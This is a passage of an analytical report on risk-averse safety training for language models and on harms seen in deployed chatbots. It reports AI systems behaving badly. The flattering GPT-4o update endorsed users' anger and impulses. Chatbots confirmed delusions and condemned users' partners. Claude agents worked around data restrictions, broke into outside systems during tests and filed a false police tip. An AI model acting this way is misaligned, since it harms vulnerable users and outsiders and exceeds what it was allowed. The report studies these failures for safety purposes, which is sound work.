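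*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of all the costs. The method ranks the new model's replies from least to most costly and does the same for a reference model, usually the one training started from. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank and lower at some, its costs are better by first-order stochastic dominance. The new model is then at least as safe under every rule that favors lower costs and ignores who bears them.

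Many pairs of models are not comparable in this way. Version B is better than version A at 999,900 ranks and worse at the other hundred, so neither dominates. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use a softer condition, in a method they call RAD:

weighted average over ranks of max(0, reference cost − new cost) ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement. The weights decide which ranks matter. Equal weights treat all ranks alike, weights on the worst 10% correspond to CVaR, and weights that rise steadily correspond to other spectral risk measures.

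The softer condition has a serious gap because it counts ranks where the new model is worse as zero. With version A as the reference and lost well-being as the cost, version B's improvement under equal weights is 0.49995 points, and it would stay the same if the hundred lost a million points each. Even a limit on average cost would reject B in that case. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% of ranks hardly helps, since B is better at nearly all of those too. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the matching risk measure improves by at least κ if no rank gets worse. They report that ranks that get worse typically almost disappear as training converges, but the condition doesn't guarantee this.

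They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a data set with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model then judged what share of replies was safe. For a second test, GPT-4o-mini compared replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that played no part in training. The table shows six of the seven weightings:

| Weights on ranks | Most that any rank counts, relative to the average | Safe replies (BeaverTails) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF (HarmBench) | More harmful than Safe RLHF (HarmBench) |
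|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Near the edge of the worst 10% (VaR) | – | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 10 | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 2 | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 3 | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 3.2 | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The model gave 55% safe replies before either kind of training and 93% after Safe RLHF. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against harm at all, and limiting average harm was enough to achieve it. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently give more safe replies than Safe RLHF, but the equal-weight and VaR versions did not. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead of less than four points is smaller than the variation between training runs. The power and exponential versions have clearer leads.

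Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version lowered the cost of the worst 10% of replies, as it was trained to do, but raised the average cost. Its replies also won fewer of the reward model's helpfulness comparisons. The versions with power and exponential weights stayed about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so they offered the better trade-off in these tests.

### An adjustable tail share

A developer may want more caution in a medical product than in one for writing stories. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single model that takes the tail share α as an input. During training, each prompt comes with a randomly chosen α, and the model writes several replies. A small network estimates the edge of the tail, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula uses that estimate to calculate CVaR. Extra parameters, about 1% of the total, adapt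 the model to each value of α.

Liu and colleagues trained the model at tail shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it at shares in between. The main tests used a model with only 70 million parameters. On the safety task, the average scores within the tail were as follows, where higher means less harmful:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
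| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained separately for the share tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches models trained for one share each. But so does the model trained only for the worst 10%, even when the test covers the worst 80%. On this task, a developer could choose the cautious setting with almost no loss in score. But the scores measure only harmlessness, so they would not show any loss of helpfulness.

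The order of averaging also matters. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR over the possible replies to each prompt, then take a plain average over prompts. This protects a user who asks an ordinary question and by chance gets a bad answer, but it gives no extra protection to someone whose unusual prompt always gets a ruinous answer, because all the replies to that prompt are equally bad and the prompt has its usual small weight in the average. If each of version B's victims were such a person, the score would equal the plain average, 50.995. Chaudhary and colleagues' procedure picks the lowest scores from a whole batch, so it can give a rare bad prompt more weight.

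Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α, and note that other fields usually follow regulations or try several values. One approach is to set α no higher than the share of the smallest group that needs protection. Li and colleagues suggest estimating that share with a privacy-protecting survey. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they toss again and let the result determine their answer. If a share β of people say yes, the group's true share is about 2β − 1/2.

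If all million users took part, the margin of error would be about 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a group of 10,000 vulnerable users, or 1% of the total, but for a group of 100 the margin would be 17 times the size of the group.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for image generators that steers each new image by a combination of average loss and CVaR, without retraining the model. This saves computation, but errors in the estimates that guide the steering also affect the result.

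### Scores and people

All the experiments with tail-based rules used tail shares far larger than the harm's frequency in the running example. RAD's CVaR version and the strictest setting in Liu and colleagues' training both use a tail share of 10%. CVaR ranks version A above version B only at tail shares below 1%, so a developer who copied these settings would still launch version B.

The tail also consists of a learned model's scores for prompts and replies. The calculation doesn't include users' well-being, and it counts ten bad replies to one person the same as one bad reply to each of ten people. If the scores are based on users' approval, harmful advice that users like won't be in the tail.

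Even a cost model trained on careful judgements of harm may rank the worst cases badly. Preference data of the kind used in BeaverTails compare two replies to the same prompt. These comparisons can teach a model that one reply about medication is more harmful than another, but they don't directly show whether it is more harmful than a reply about explosives. Identifying the tail of worst replies across many prompts requires comparing replies to different prompts, so the cost model must extrapolate, and it has the fewest examples to learn from where the harm is rarest.

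Chittepu and colleagues' main safety test used the same cost model that guided training, so the test could miss that model's errors. Liu and colleagues checked their results with a separate language model as judge, and the ranking of methods stayed much the same. This makes it less likely that their model only learned to get high scores from one scorer, but they acknowledge having no human evaluation.

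A better test would estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each prompt before and after training, for instance with Angell and colleagues' method. People would then need to judge how severe the failures it found were. Zhao and colleagues calculated exact probabilities, but only for one prompt and replies of at most two tokens.

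## What has been observed in deployed chatbots

The training experiments used small models and mostly simulated users. Companies that run popular chatbots have also published some of their records of real use. The best-documented failure is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched in April 2025 based on good average scores and withdrew within days.

### A launch on good averages

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed, because such clicks can favor agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it generally did.

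The model flattered users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most people could probably dismiss this, but someone in a crisis might not.

A user whose anger the chatbot has just endorsed may click thumbs-up and return the next day, so the harm can raise the approval and usage that an A/B test measures. Replacing the average with CVaR would not have helped, since these users would have given high scores. The trial may also have been large enough to include rare harms. If it had reached only 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a harm that affects one person in 10,000 would still have affected about 50 of them. OpenAI itself says the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

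The tests before the A/B trial had a similar gap. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The expert testers had not been told to look for flattery, though some sensed a problem anyway.

OpenAI recognized the problem on a Sunday, two days after completing the release, when every user could already have encountered the flawed version. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full withdrawal the next day, which took about 24 hours. A staged release would have limited the damage only if the first stage had lasted longer than the roughly three days OpenAI took to notice the problem.

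OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that problems with personality or reliability, deception, and invented facts could block a launch. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The power to block is the most relevant change for rare harms, because it can stop a launch no matter how many users are satisfied. The volunteers may have little in common with people in crisis, and long-term satisfaction leaves out users who have left. Satisfaction may also be high among users who have come to believe something false and are grateful for it.

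### Counting people in distress

One of OpenAI's main lessons was that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026), so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The two groups overlap, so we cannot add the figures.

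These figures count users in distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. Many would have been in distress without the chatbot, and a good reply may have helped some of them. False alarms could also inflate the figures. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 and nobody corrected for this, false alarms would make up two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

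### Why hard cases get their own tests

A random sample of traffic contains very few of these conversations. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 1,000 messages would include an average of 0.5 with signs of suicidal thoughts, and finding 1,000 of them would take a sample of about 2 million. This is why OpenAI tests separately on hard cases. Each of the three tests below has more than 1,000 conversations, and an automatic grader checks whether the replies comply with the company's guidelines.

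| Subject | Compliant before the October 2025 update | Compliant after | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in failures in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

A hard-case test averages scores over a small, dangerous part of the traffic. CVaR also averages over a small part, the cases with the worst scores, but OpenAI selects its test cases by subject and difficulty. The test can therefore include a conversation in which a user happily accepts terrible advice, which a CVaR of users' ratings would leave out.

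OpenAI reports that the failure rate in real traffic fell by 65%, but doesn't give the rate itself. It could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people in distress received one reply a week, the first case would leave 42,000 bad replies a week and the second 4,200. After the update, 9% of replies on the suicide test still failed, but that rate can't be applied to these people because the test conversations are harder than ordinary ones on the subject.

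Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. When OpenAI asked them to judge responses, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A compliance score above 90% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, but it is weaker evidence that any given clinician would approve of its replies. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the evaluated model than from GPT-4o, which is a different baseline from the one in the table.

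An independent test from August 2026 by Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, found further progress. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 imaginary users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as by helping write a farewell note.

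The comparison is fair because every model was tested with the same imaginary users, whereas in real traffic no two people have the same conversation. But Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps. Many of the imaginary users were also deliberately difficult cases, so the 36% rate among them isn't an estimate of how many real people have a chatbot confirm their delusions.

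### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harmful patterns in real conversations instead. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. A conversation can push someone in any of these directions, and they rated how strongly it might do so:

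- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms a delusion, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, and follows it without much thought.

The sample consisted of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale.

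Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that this rate would amount to 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. The other two each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

Some conversations also contained evidence that the distortion had happened, not just that there was a risk of it. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or sending confrontational messages. In 0.018%, users had done something on the chatbot's advice that didn't reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot and regretted it at once. Both rates are above the running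 example's p of 0.01%, though the unit here is a conversation and the harms range from an embarrassing text message to serious financial loss.

Rates this low are very sensitive to classifier errors. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people had not rated severe. If the real classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The rate could also be too low, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise.

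### Where the risk is, and who approves of it

Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

An average over all conversations can improve without anyone's conversations becoming safer. Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are about relationships and half are about software, and it gives bad advice in 8% of the relationship conversations and 1% of the software ones. The overall rate is 4.5%. If the number of software conversations doubles, the overall rate falls to 3.3%, although just as many people get bad advice about their relationships as before. Reporting a separate rate for each subject would show that neither rate had changed.

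In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average, for all three kinds of distortion and regardless of subject. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their values or judgement, partly because Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases.

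Users can therefore report harms they recognize through their ratings, but they may also give high ratings to conversations that harm them in ways they don't notice. The ratings support a central assumption of the experiment in which 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, that some real people approve of conversations that may be bad for them. They don't show that a deployed model has learned to single those people out. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

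Companies rarely train directly on clicks, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. The share of disempowering replies among the selected answers stayed roughly the same as the sets grew, though it should have fallen if the reward model gave such replies lower scores.

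On these prompts, the reward model scored disempowering replies about the same as other replies. That is better than the clicks, but it would do little to stop a language model that already gives disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial, though, and companies combine reward models like this one with other training signals. Some of the replies may also have been what the user wanted. A direct answer to a moral question counted as disempowering, and people sometimes have good reasons to ask for one.

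The share of risky conversations among the rated ones rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the paper doesn't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. Better models can also change who leaves a rating. Suppose 200 of 10,000 rated conversations are risky, or 2%. If the model then improves and 4,000 complaints about ordinary mistakes disappear, the same 200 make up 3.3% of the remaining 6,000.

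### People who never rate the chatbot

Some of these conversations also affected people who were not taking part. Chatbots called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, after hearing only one side of the story. Users who came to believe in a conspiracy confronted the supposed conspirators. The partners and supposed conspirators could not have rated these conversations, even if they used the chatbot themselves.

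Models that can act on the web may harm outsiders more directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

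Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted on July 18 to a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. If the tip had looked more convincing, the harm would have fallen on detectives and the victim's family, and no user's rating would have changed.

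Suppose version B in the running example harms no users but ruins a hundred outsiders. All million users are then at 51, so version B beats version A under every rule in this comparison, including maximin. Adding the outsiders to the population includes their harm in the comparison, but the developer must then decide whom else to add. If the developer counts everyone in the world, a tail share of 0.1% covers about 8 million people, most of whom are badly off for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A separate limit on harm to outsiders is simpler. The Dutch rules for chemical plants work this way, protecting people who live nearby whether or not they buy anything from the plant.

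The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had given the models access to the real internet, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, a rate of less than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so nothing similar could have happened in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test, in which the model had internet access and its usual safeguards were off.

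All of these incidents happened in tests or internal use, so they don't measure how often customers' agents harm outsiders. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This protects the public from the company's tests, but not from agents that customers send onto the web.

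### What happened to the users afterwards?

The consequences of a conversation usually begin after it ends, but Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next. They could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their figures for actual distortion as a likely lower limit.

The most serious outcomes may not appear in the ratings. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died. A company's statistics might count her among the users who show signs of suicidal planning, but message logs don't record deaths. We also cannot tell from a single case whether she would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently, or if she had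 never used one.

There are far too many conversations for people to read closely, though doing so would help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers.

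A/B tests could provide some of the missing evidence. They assign users to versions at random, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the update. Companies now use these tests mainly to compare approval and use, but they could also compare signs of distress. Suppose a million users get version B and another million keep the old version. In a given week, about 1,500 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning regardless of the version. Chance alone produces differences between the groups with a standard deviation of about 55, so if version B added 100 cases, a test using the usual statistical standard would miss the effect more than half the time.

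A one-week test with 3.2 million users in each group would detect the effect about 90% of the time, provided that the harm appears within the week and the detector recognizes it. The two groups together would make up less than 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The update would harm about 320 people during the test, compared with 80,000 if it went straight to all users.
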